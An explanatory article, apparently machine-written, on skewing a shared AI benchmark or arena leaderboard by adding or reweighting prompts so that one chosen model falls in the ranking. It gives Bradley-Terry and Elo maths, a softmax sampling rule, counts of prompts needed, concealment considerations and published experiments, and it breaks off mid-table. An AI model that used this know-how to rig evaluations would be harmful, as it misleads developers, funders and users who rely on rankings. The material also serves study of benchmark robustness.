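# Adding Prompts to a Shared Benchmark to Lower One Model's Rating

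## What does it mean to aim a benchmark's prompts at one model?

A benchmark is a shared test for AI models. It consists of a set of prompts, such as exam questions, coding tasks or everyday requests, and a rule that turns each model's answers into a score. A leaderboard ranks the models by score. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings built on user votes affect which models people use, who gets funding and how much developers earn.

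Most benchmark scores are averages over prompts, so a model's score depends on which prompts are included as well as how well the model answers them. Anyone who can change the set of prompts can therefore change the ranking without changing any model. Aiming prompts at a model means adding prompts to a shared evaluation set, or raising the weight of prompts already there, so that one chosen model falls in the ranking. That model is the target model, and every other model on the leaderboard is a rival.

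In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) openly added prompts "targeted at bringing down the rating" of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from their own company, Google, to stress-test rating methods. They were more likely to draw prompts on which Gemini did worse.

Aiming prompts at one model is easy to confuse with prompt injection, false voting and training on the test. Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, which changes how the model behaves, whereas the prompts here are ordinary test items that the model answers as it would anywhere else. In false voting, voters misreport which answer they liked better. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish this from what they call strategic prompting, where the votes are sincere and only the mix of prompts is skewed, though their experiments use the skew to raise a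 favoured model's rating rather than lower another's. Training on the test changes the model and raises its score, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how many test datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

The definition includes a purpose, but a change in prompts can lower a model's rating even if nobody intends it to. In May 2026, the Arena leaderboard began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these chats skew towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. The change wasn't aimed at any model, but it could lower the rating of a model that is weak at coding, just as it could if a competitor had arranged it.

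### Fixed question sets and arenas

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by where their questions come from (a static dataset or a live stream) and how they are scored (against a known correct answer or by human preference). Two of the four combinations matter most here.

The more common kind of benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model answers the same questions and a program checks the answers, which makes the test cheap and easy to repeat. The results fill an outcome matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Adding a prompt adds a column, and normally only the people who maintain the test can do that. Questions from fixed sets can leak into training data, which is one reason live alternatives exist.

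An arena is the live alternative. The largest began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, then became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie, or marking both as bad. The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues deliberately preset no prompts because they wanted to collect questions that resemble real use, and Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. By January 2024 the project had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Arena (2026) now reports more than 82 million votes in total and more than 10 million users a month.

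So every voter on an arena also writes part of the test. Voters have less control than the maintainer of a fixed set, whose new questions reach every model, because each arena prompt reaches only the two models that the site happens to draw. If the site drew uniformly from 50 models, each would appear in 4% of battles. An arena's outcome matrix is therefore mostly empty, and the ratings have to come from scattered pairwise results.

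### From answers to a rating

On a fixed set the usual score is mean accuracy. Write $s_{m,i}$ for the score of model $m$ on prompt $i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $w_i$ for the weight of that prompt. Then

$$\text{Acc}(m)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{m,i}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the share of correct answers. Giving a prompt a weight of 3 has the same effect as entering it three times, so the definition above treats adding prompts and raising weights as one practice.

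Some benchmarks use the mean win rate, which ignores the size of a score and looks only at whom a model beats. For $M$ models and $N$ prompts or tasks, the version in *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, comes to

$$W(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq m}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_{m,i}>s_{k,i}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_{m,i}=s_{k,i}]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A tie earns half a win. (Conventions differ: *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* gives a full win for a tie.)

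A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are present. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives a small example. One model scores 10, 10, 10 on three tasks and another scores 12, 12, 8, so the second wins two tasks out of three. When a third model is added with scores of 9, 9, 9, the first model beats it on every task and the second beats it on only two, so the original models tie with mean win rates of two thirds. Adding models can therefore change a ranking even if the prompts stay the same.

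Arenas need a rule that copes with incomplete pairings, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a single number $\xi$ and supposes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B-\xi_A}}.$$

A computer then finds the values of $\xi$ that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between the values have meaning, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any prediction.

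The Elo scale, familiar from chess, uses the same curve in different units. In the form that Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give, a model with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against one with rating $R_B$ of

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Turning the formula round gives the lead that corresponds to a win rate $p$:

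$$R_A-R_B=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.6$ the odds are 1.5, the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and the lead is about 70 points. For $p=0.5$ the odds are even and the lead is zero. A 70-point lead on a leaderboard can look like a clear difference in class, even though the better model loses about four times in ten.

Arena fits Bradley-Terry and displays the result on the Elo scale. It did once run true Elo, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. Most models on the site stay the same from month to month, so in December 2023 the organisers switched to a single fit over the whole history, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the site's leaderboards, still implements Bradley-Terry. For display,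 Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step that it calls purely cosmetic. (The result matches the chess scale if the fit uses powers of ten; coefficients from the formula with $e$ need a factor of about 174 instead.)

The basic Bradley-Terry formula includes two models and a result, but not the prompt. Chiang and colleagues correct for uneven pairings by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair, so pairs drawn often don't count for more. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) keeps a correction of this kind. It doesn't adjust for an uneven mix of questions, so a thousand votes on Hungarian grammar carry as much weight in the basic fit as a thousand votes on everything else.

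*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model leads Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the analyst removes exactly the votes that matter most, and someone who adds prompts can't be that precise. Still, it indicates how small a lead at the top can be.

### Three models and four prompts

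A small invented example shows the whole mechanism. Three models answer four prompts, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Rival X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Rival Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

The target model has a clear lead. Someone then duplicates prompt 4, the only one the target model fails. The last column below comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pairwise comparisons of the models on every prompt, with a tie counted as half a win for each model.

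| Extra copies of prompt 4 | Target model | Rival X | Rival Y | X's lead over the target model (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | −93 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% | +58 |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 57% | +101 |

One copy produces a tie for first place, two put X in first, and three put the target model last, even though the models' answers stay the same.

Accuracy, Bradley-Terry scores and mean win rate put the models in the same order in every row. This is expected, because *fev-bench* shows that average win rate, average rank and Bradley-Terry scores give the same order when every model is evaluated on every task. Switching between these rules would not have protected the target model here.

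Literal copies of prompt 4 would be easy to spot, but any new prompt on which the three models get the results 0, 1, 1 affects the ratings in the same way, even if its wording is completely different. Reweighting also works, without any new prompts. In another example, from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, two models tie with scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 on four datasets. If the first two datasets are counted as a single scenario, one model wins one scenario and the other wins two. Combining the last two instead reverses the lead.

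The answers alone don't determine which row of the table is the correct ranking. If most real use resembles prompt 4, the bottom row describes the models better than the top row does, and the original test was the skewed one. Any redundancy among the prompts carries over into the average, as Liu and colleagues stress, and this is as true of the original prompts as of the added ones. Calling a set of added prompts a distortion therefore assumes some idea of what the mix should have been.

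### Hard prompts and targeted prompts

Suppose all three models fail the new prompt in the example. Their accuracies drop from 75%, 50% and 25% to 60%, 40% and 20%. Each model loses a fifth of its score, so the order stays the same. In general, adding $k$ such prompts to a set of $N$ multiplies every accuracy by $N/(N+k)$. The gaps shrink (on the Elo scale, the target model's lead over X falls from 93 points to about 72), but no number of such prompts can reverse the order.

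A prompt is aimed at one model when its margin, a rival's score on the prompt minus the target model's score, is positive. In the clearest case, the target model fails the prompt and all the rivals pass. A prompt that is equally hard for every model has a margin of zero for every rival.

Real prompts are seldom this tidy. Difficult questions tend to lower models' scores and widen the gaps between them, and maintainers often want such questions for the wider gaps. Arena runs a separate Expert leaderboard on the 5.5% of its prompts it rates most demanding, and reports sharper separations between models there. Some model will always lose the most when a benchmark adds harder prompts. Targeting depends on how the prompts were chosen. A maintainer who wants a harder test looks for questions that models in general fail, while someone aiming at one model looks at that model's results and then checks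 that the others do better.

The two searches find different prompts. Liu and colleagues define a prompt's separability as the average size of the difference it makes between two models, taken over all pairs. Their experiment used 17 models, which form 136 pairs. If answers are either right or wrong, a prompt that nine models pass and eight fail splits 72 of those pairs, while a prompt that only the target model fails splits 16. The second prompt also has a pass rate of 94%, so it counts as easy by the usual measure of difficulty.

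## How are the prompts chosen, and how many does it take?

### Drawing the prompts that a model does badly on

The ideal prompts for lowering a model's rating are ones that only this model fails. A real prompt pool contains few of these, and most prompts give mixed results. To lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating, Liu and colleagues therefore used adversarial sampling, which favours the prompts the model does worst on without excluding the rest.

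Liu and colleagues started from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts that its makers chose because the prompts separate strong models. For every prompt and every pair of their 17 models, a judge model (Gemini 1.5 Pro again) compared the two answers and gave a payoff of +1, +½, 0, −½ or −1, from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second. They had the judge make each comparison eight times, four in each order in case it favoured whichever answer came first, and averaged the results.

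The sampling rule has two steps. First, average the target model's payoff on prompt $i$ over all $M$ opponents:

$$\bar u_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r} u_i(\text{target},r).$$

Then draw prompt $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\lambda \bar u_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda \bar u_j}}.$$

This second formula is a softmax, a standard way of turning a list of numbers into probabilities. The minus sign gives prompts with lower payoffs higher probabilities, and $\lambda$ controls how much higher. The ratio of two prompts' probabilities depends only on the difference between their payoffs, because $p_i/p_j=e^{\lambda(\bar u_j-\bar u_i)}$. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda=10$, so a prompt with a payoff of −0.5 is $e^{2}$, or about 7, times as likely as one at −0.3, and $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as one at +0.5.

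In an invented pool of 500 prompts, the target model does well overall, with an average payoff of +0.19, but does badly on 25 of the prompts.

| $\lambda$ | Draws at −0.5 (25 prompts) | Draws at −0.2 (75 prompts) | Draws at +0.1 (200 prompts) | Draws at +0.5 (200 prompts) | Average payoff of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | +0.19 |
| 1 | 9% | 21% | 42% | 28% | +0.09 |
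| 5 | 47% | 32% | 19% | 2.5% | −0.27 |
| 10 | 86% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% | −0.45 |

At $\lambda=0$ the rule ignores the results and draws evenly. At $\lambda=1$ the draws still favour the target model on average, so adding them would only erode its rating slowly. At $\lambda=10$ nearly all the draws come from the worst 25 prompts, and if the same prompt can come up repeatedly, 250 draws contain each of those prompts eight or nine times. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe what they added as redundant copies. (By the time they had added 250, Gemini's Elo rank had dropped well below first place.)

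Why not simply add the single worst prompt 250 times? As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the rule does exactly that. The softmax is what comes out if the chooser wants a low payoff but also puts some value on variety. In symbols, it maximises

$$-\sum_i p_i\bar u_i+\frac{1}{\lambda}H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the prompts. Liu and colleagues use the same form elsewhere in their paper for players in a game who usually, but not always, pick their best move. For someone adding prompts in secret, variety would also have a practical use, since 250 copies of one question are conspicuous.

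The rule uses the average payoff against all opponents, so it doesn't account for which ones are close to the target model in the ranking. Suppose that on some prompt the target model beats its nearest rival outright, loses outright to ten weaker models, and ties with everyone else. Its average payoff over the 17 models is $(1-10)/17$, or about −0.53, so the rule draws this prompt often. But the nearest rival may have done even worse on it, and then each copy helps the target model stay ahead of that rival. A chooser who cares about one rival should instead sort prompts by the target model's margin against that rival.

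### How many prompts it takes under a mean

Suppose the target model leads a rival by $g$ over $n$ prompts, where $g$ is a difference in mean score (0.04 for a 4-point lead). In total the target model is then $ng$ correct answers ahead. Someone adds $k$ prompts on which the rival's average margin is $m$, which gives the rival $km$ answers back. After the additions, the rival's mean minus the target model's mean is

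$$\frac{km-ng}{n+k}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the rival is ahead exactly when

$$k>\frac{ng}{m}.$$

If a benchmark has 500 prompts and the target model leads by 4 points, it is 20 answers ahead. If the rival passes nine in ten of the added prompts and the target model passes one in ten, the average margin is 0.8, so 25 additions produce a tie and the 26th puts the rival ahead. The formula also matches the earlier four-prompt example, in which one extra copy produced a tie.

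The table gives the number of additions that produces a tie when the lead is 4 points.

| Average margin | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of added prompts needed, and so does doubling either the lead or the size of the benchmark. A large benchmark is safer only because the chooser has to find more prompts. The threshold is always $g/m$ of the original set, which is 5% for a 4-point lead and a margin of 0.8. Raising the weights of existing prompts by a total of more than 25, with the same average margin, also puts the rival ahead.

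Prompts that all models fail add nothing to $km$, so the target model stays 20 answers ahead no matter how many of them the chooser adds.

This matters because collecting every prompt the target model gets wrong also picks up many that its rival fails. Say the target model scores 80% on the 500 prompts and its rival scores 76%, and both fail the same 50 prompts. The target model has 100 failures, of which the rival passes 50. Copying failures at random gains the rival an average of 0.5 per copy, so a tie takes 40 copies. Copying only from the 50 that the rival passes takes 20. Sampling by pairwise payoff mostly avoids the shared failures. If the judge finds two answers equally bad, the payoff is zero, and at $\lambda=10$ the sampling rule draws a prompt with a payoff of zero about 148 times less often than one at −0.5.

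If copies would be too conspicuous, the chooser has to search for new prompts. In the same example, if new prompts resemble the old ones, one in ten will be a prompt that the rival passes and the target model fails, so finding the 21 that put the rival ahead would take about 210 trials. The search gets much harder if the target model is better than its rival in every area, because there may be almost no prompts where the rival wins.

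Measured margins also tend to be too large. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some of the failures a chooser collects happened by chance and won't recur when the benchmark runs the model again. If the target model would pass 30% of the collected prompts on a second run and the rival would pass 90%, the real margin is 0.6, and overturning the 20-answer lead takes more than 33 prompts. Copying a recorded result avoids this problem because the copy keeps the original failure.

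In an arena, each prompt goes to only two models, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the number of prompts needed still grows with the size of the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 votes from LMArena, letting the manipulator add about 10% to the votes and varying the dataset from a quarter of its original size to twice that size. The best achievable change in rank stayed almost the same, so the number of additions needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, though changing ranks by adding prompts became slightly easier in larger datasets. In the original dataset, ranks began to move with as few as 500 added prompts. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the equivalent there would be around 25,000. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at about 200,000 votes and reached that size by resampling old ones.

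The size of the lead also matters in an arena. In a regression on eleven factors, models with a larger Elo gap to the model one place above them gained fewer places from added prompts, though the factors together explained only about half the variation.

### What the chooser needs to know

For 500 prompts, 136 pairs of models and eight judgements per pair, the sampling rule's full table takes 544,000 judgements, and Liu and colleagues note that filling such a table can be costly. Targeting one model takes only 64,000, because the rule only uses that model's comparisons with its 16 rivals. If the benchmark has an answer key and the chooser has one rival in mind, even less data is needed. The chooser can run both models on each candidate prompt and keep the ones that the rival passes and the target model fails.

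Some methods shorten the search before anyone grades an answer. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) wanted to spare human annotators from comparing answers that are equally good or equally bad. One example prompt asks for a sentence containing "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One model writes that a man sits at a table in a kitchen and the other that the kitchen sits at the table, so the choice is easy. To find prompts that make the choice easy, they ranked prompts by how much two models differed in the probabilities they assigned to the words of their own answers. In the top 20% of prompts, people declared up to 54% fewer ties than in a random sample.

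The models in that study are small (3 to 12 billion parameters) and now old. A large difference also doesn't show which model gave the better answer, so a chooser would still have to check. The method needs word probabilities from both models, which developers of closed models often don't provide. But the study indicates that a chooser could discard many useless prompts without paying for any judgements.

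Knowing a category in which the target model is weak can be enough. Fleisig and colleagues tested the reverse case, where they tried to raise a favoured model's rating by adding battles in the language in which it ranked highest. To lower a model's rating, one would use the language in which it ranks lowest. Finding the best of about 40 languages for each of the 55 models took less than five minutes in total on one processor. Sorting prompts by LMArena's existing labels for complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics worked about as well as sorting by language.

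A category gives a smaller margin than a hand-picked set of prompts. If the target model is 10 points worse than its rival at mathematics, random mathematics prompts have an average margin of 0.1, and overturning the 4-point lead takes more than 200 of them rather than 25. But mathematics prompts are easy to write, and nobody has to test them on any model first. The target model must be weaker than its rival in the category. If they are equally bad at mathematics, the margin is zero and the added prompts do nothing.

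The results on languages probably overstate what a small category can do. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 battles. With two models per battle, 20 battles give each of the 55 models less than one appearance on average, so a model could look strong in a language because it had won once or twice. The experiment then copied existing battles along with their results, including any lucky wins. In the regression, the best predictor of a large gain was having few battles in the chosen language, which fits this explanation. New prompts in such a language would produce new results, and the apparent advantage might disappear.

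### Is the best choice hard to compute?

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem in elections long before model leaderboards existed. Each prompt corresponds to a voter and each model to a candidate. If a prompt has a right answer, its results are equivalent to an approval ballot, with a "yes" for every model that passes and a "no" for the others. The model with the most approvals has the highest accuracy.

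Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, ask what an election's organiser can achieve by changing who takes part. In destructive control by adding voters, the organiser has a pool of unregistered voters, may register at most $k$ of them, and wants to stop one candidate from being the sole winner. On a benchmark, the registered voters are the existing prompts, the pool is the set of prompts that the chooser could add, and the unwanted candidate is the target model. The organiser knows how everyone would vote, as a chooser with the full outcome matrix would. (They consider this realistic in many settings, such as a university department where colleagues know one another's positions after endless discussions.)

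When models are rated by accuracy, the best prompts are easy to find. For each rival, one computes its margin on every prompt in the pool, sorts the prompts from highest margin to lowest, and adds up the top $k$, stopping early if the margins fall to zero. If the total exceeds the target model's lead over that rival, counted in correct answers, these prompts put the rival ahead. If it doesn't, no other $k$ prompts can, because replacing any of them with a prompt further down the list can't raise the total. For 16 rivals and a pool of 10,000 prompts, this means sorting 16 lists, which a laptop does in moments.

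Whoever adds the prompts has to try every rival, because the closest one isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose the target model leads X by three answers and Y by five. If the pool contains only two prompts that X passes and the target model fails, X can't catch up. If it contains eight that Y passes and the target model fails, adding six of them puts Y in front.

The procedure is simple because scores add up prompt by prompt and only one rival has to overtake the target model. The same argument works for the mean win rate, since each prompt adds a fixed amount to each model's total as long as the set of models stays the same. It also works for Bradley-Terry ratings when every model has answered every prompt, because they then rank the models in the same order as the mean win rate. In an arena, where only some of the models answer each prompt, it is only a rule of thumb.

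#### Pushing a model below many rivals

When the target model has to fall below several rivals at once, sorting prompts by a single margin no longer works, because the same set of prompts has to serve every rival. If the target and rival Y both fail a prompt that rival X passes, adding it may help X overtake the target but does nothing for Y. If the target passes a prompt that Y fails, adding it sets Y back.

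With two rivals, a program can keep track of both running totals. If it adds 50 prompts with right-or-wrong results, each total ends between −50 and +50, which makes 101 possible values per total and about 10,000 combinations. With five rivals there are about 10 billion, because each further rival multiplies the number of combinations to track by 101.

The extreme case is to push the target model into last place. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that constructive control by adding voters, where the organiser adds voters to make a chosen candidate win, is NP-complete under approval voting. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Swapping passes and fails on every ballot turns the candidate with the most approvals into the model with the most failures. Making a candidate the sole winner then becomes pushing a model below all its rivals, so that problem is NP-complete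 as well.

Their proof, translated into prompts, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the target model has 12 rivals, and the benchmark has two prompts that the target passes and every rival fails. The chooser may add four prompts from a pool, each of which the target and exactly three rivals fail. The target then has four failures. A rival starts with two, so it finishes above the target only if it fails at most one new prompt. The new prompts produce 12 failures among the 12 rivals, so for every rival to finish above the target, each must fail exactly one. The chooser therefore has to find four prompts whose trios of failing rivals cover all 12 without overlapping. This is a small case of exact cover, which is NP-complete in general.

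#### Stopping a leader and choosing a winner under other rules

The contrast between stopping one candidate and electing another depends on the voting rule. Hemaspaandra and colleagues cover three: approval voting, plurality, where each voter gives one point to a favourite, and Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every other candidate head to head among a majority of voters. They prove that stopping a candidate by adding voters is easy under all three, and that the smallest sufficient set of voters is also easy to find. (The results on choosing the winner under plurality and Condorcet voting go back to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1992.)

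*A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2014) covers only the choice of a winner, and only under rules that give points for positions in a voter's ranking. The Borda rule, for instance, gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it. If each prompt yields a ranking of all the models without ties, a model's Borda total is its mean win rate on a different scale.

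| Rule | Counterpart on a benchmark | Stopping the leader by adding voters | Making a chosen candidate win by adding voters | Proved or restated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One point per prompt for the best model | Easy | Easy | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2005) |
| Condorcet | A model must beat each other model on most prompts | Easy | NP-complete | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2005) |
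| Approval | Accuracy | Easy | NP-complete | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2005) |
| One point for each of the top one, two or three | One point per prompt for each of the best few models | Not covered | Easy | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2014) |
| One point for each of the top four or more (a fixed number) | The same with a longer list | Not covered | NP-complete | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2014) |
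| Borda | Mean win rate, without ties | Not covered | NP-complete | Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2014) |

The 2014 paper has a few more easy cases: rules that give a point to everyone except the last one or two candidates, rules that reward only the top two, and the rule that gives two points for first place, none for last and one for everyone else. Giving three points for first place in that last rule makes the problem NP-complete, as it is for all other rules in the class. The theorem doesn't cover stopping a leader, but the sorting argument works for all these rules because their points add up across voters. Reversing every ranking turns the Borda winner into the Borda loser, so pushing a model into last place on mean win rate is as hard as making a chosen model win.

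Related work keeps the voters fixed and changes their ballots. In *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery*, Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2016) suppose that someone can pay voters to move a disliked candidate down their rankings. The benchmark equivalent would be altering or regrading existing prompts so that the target model does worse on them. A developer who trains on the test instead moves its own model up the rankings. In the paper's four-voter example under the Borda rule, the leader has 9 points and the runner-up has 6. If one voter moves the leader down two places, the leader loses two points and the runner-up gains one, so they tie at 7.

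Finding the smallest such change is easy for the Borda rule, for other scoring rules unless their point values are enormous, and for maximin, which scores candidates by their worst head-to-head result. It is NP-hard for Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories. Finding the smallest change that moves a favourite up until it wins is NP-hard for Borda, maximin and Copeland. These theorems don't apply to added prompts, but under Borda and maximin they show the same pattern, in which stopping a leader is easier than making a chosen candidate win.

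These hardness results give a leaderboard little protection, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and a chooser rarely needs the smallest possible set of prompts. With five models and right-or-wrong answers, there are only 32 patterns of passes and failures, so even with a huge pool the chooser only has to decide how many prompts of each pattern to add. If the pool has plenty of prompts that only the target model fails, the chooser can just add those. When the target leads the bottom model by 40 percentage points over 500 prompts, adding 201 such prompts puts it last. Making a chosen model win is NP-complete under the Borda rule, but Fleisig and colleagues still raised the ranks of favoured models by trying about 40 languages and keeping the best one.

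## How far have added prompts moved ratings in experiments?

### Lowering Gemini 1.5 Pro

Only one published experiment appears to have lowered a chosen model's rating by adding prompts, and the fall was steep. Liu and colleagues began with Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place on Elo among their 17 models. By the time they had added 250 targeted prompts to the original 500, it had dropped a long way down the ranking. They continued to 500 additions. (Under the equilibrium ratings that they propose as a replacement for Elo, Gemini stayed first throughout.)

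These additions are large, since 250 prompts make up a third of the enlarged set and 500 make up half. In the invented pool from the previous section, the target model's average payoff was +0.19 and the draws at $\lambda=10$ averaged −0.45. Adding 250 such draws to 500 prompts lowers the model's average to just below zero, where a model wins about as often as it loses, and adding 500 lowers it to −0.13. Adding 50 would leave it at about +0.13, and whether the model then kept first place would depend on the runner-up. We can't tell from the real experiment how few prompts would have been enough, because 250 was the smallest addition reported.

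Gemini was also the judge, and language models tend to favour their own answers, which may partly explain why Gemini started in first place. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their rankings as an objective assessment of the models. The fall is less open to this objection, because copying the columns of an outcome matrix in which one model scores badly lowers that model's average whoever the judge is. A different judge would have changed which prompts got copied and where the fall began.

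A more serious limit is that no model answered any new prompts. The added prompts were copies of existing ones, with the recorded results reused. Liu and colleagues also tried adding up to 1,000 near copies, which skewed the Elo ranking in much the same way, but they made these by adding random noise of at most 0.01 to the recorded payoffs. Each payoff is the average of eight judgements made in half-point steps, so changing one judgement by one step would move the payoff by about 0.06. New wordings of a prompt would probably change the results far more than this noise did.

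The models are also old. The Gemini version dates from May 2024, and its strongest rivals were that year's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment is good evidence about how Elo ratings respond to copied prompts, but it doesn't show which current models' ratings would be easy to lower.

### Raising a model with its best language

There is more evidence on raising a model's rating than on lowering it. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can submit any prompt to Chatbot Arena any number of times, and could therefore inflate a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. Fleisig and colleagues later tested this on about 100,000 real Arena votes. For each of 55 models, they copied up to 10,000 battles in the language in which that model ranked highest, then refitted the ratings.

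The largest gain was 15 places, and several models reached the top five. The paper gives three cases.

| Favoured model | Language of the added prompts | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Croatian | 38 | 23 |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46 | 32 |

When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by topic labels instead of languages, the largest gain was 14 places. A modest excess of mathematics or creative writing prompts is harder to notice than a sudden wave of Hungarian ones. Choosing prompts was nearly as effective as false voting, which raised models by up to 20 places on the same data.

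Copied lucky wins could explain much of these gains, and one person's vote could account for a large part of a model's rise. If a language has only 20 battles, 10,000 random draws copy each one about 500 times. An average model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 battles. If such a model normally wins half its battles and won its only battle in the chosen language, the copies raise its win rate from 50% to 56%, which is worth about 42 Elo points against an average opponent. This estimate is somewhat high, because the copied defeats also lower the opponent's rating, so beating it counts for less.

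In the regression described earlier, large gains were also associated with what Fleisig and colleagues call Elo density, the number of models rated up to 50 points higher. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning only 57% of the time, so a model just below a dense cluster can pass many others without improving much. A model's total number of battles made almost no difference.

The regression isn't accurate enough to forecast how far a particular model would move. Its predictions were typically off by about 2.7 places, even for the models used to fit it, and eleven factors are a lot for 55 models. The errors would probably be larger on a different leaderboard.

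The same number of added prompts could move a model by several places or by none, depending on how close the other models' ratings are. In the crowded middle of a leaderboard, a rise of 15 places may take only a few dozen rating points. Near the top, where customers and journalists look, the models may be further apart, or the first two may be almost tied.

### What happens on a larger leaderboard

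The Bradley-Terry fit explains why the number of additions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. It looks for the ratings that maximise a sum with one term per vote:

$$\sum_{\text{votes}}\log P(\text{recorded winner beats recorded loser}).$$

Counting every vote twice doubles the sum for any set of ratings, so the same ratings are still the best. Only the proportions of different results matter. Adding 10% more votes with a given mix of results therefore shifts the ratings equally on a small leaderboard and a large one.

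For the same reason, the largest datasets in the scaling experiment provide little independent evidence. They consist of resampled votes, so they have nearly the same proportions as the original, and the formula predicts linear scaling for them.

Some of LMArena's leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the experiment did, so the published figures apply to them more or less directly. Ratings would first move at around 500 added prompts, and the largest movements would come with up to 10,000. The main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. By the earlier estimate, its ratings would first move at about 25,000 added prompts, and an addition of 10% would be 500,000 prompts.

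A real leaderboard, though, grows by gaining new votes and new models, not by copying its old votes. Fleisig and colleagues say the live site has about 300 models, compared with 55 in their data. If those 300 models cover a similar range of ratings, the average gap between neighbours is about a fifth as large, and the same shift in points moves a model more places. But a large leaderboard also has more battles in every language, so fewer ratings within a language depend on one or two lucky wins. Neither effect appears in an experiment that resamples the same 55 models.

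### Would the same method lower a chosen model?

Fleisig and colleagues only raised models' ratings, so the effect of trying to lower one has to be inferred. The inference starts from a symmetry in the Bradley-Terry model. Reversing the winner of every vote changes the sign of each rating and reverses the ranking. Lowering a model in the real data is therefore the same calculation as raising it in the reversed data, so the rating rule itself protects no better against lowering a rating than against raising one.

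Lowering a model's rating by adding prompts requires a category of prompts in which that model does worse than the models just below it. This requirement is easy to meet for the leader of a leaderboard, because any category in which it isn't first is a possible choice. A model near the bottom is harder to lower, since it has little room to rank worse anywhere. The number of places a model loses depends on how many models are rated close below it, just as the number gained depends on how many are rated close above.

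When Reka Core climbed from 33rd to 18th, at least 15 models that had been above it ended up below it, but nobody had chosen those models as targets, and each may have lost only one place. Pushing a particular model far down would require prompts that suit many of its rivals at once, rather than just one.

Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes and the target model wins 60% of its battles against opponents of average strength, which puts it about 70 Elo points above them. Someone then adds prompts from a category where the target is weak, and the site draws the target for these prompts as often as for any others. The table shows roughly how many Elo points the target loses if its opponents' ratings stay the same.

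| Prompts added | Target wins 40% of the added battles | Target wins none of them |
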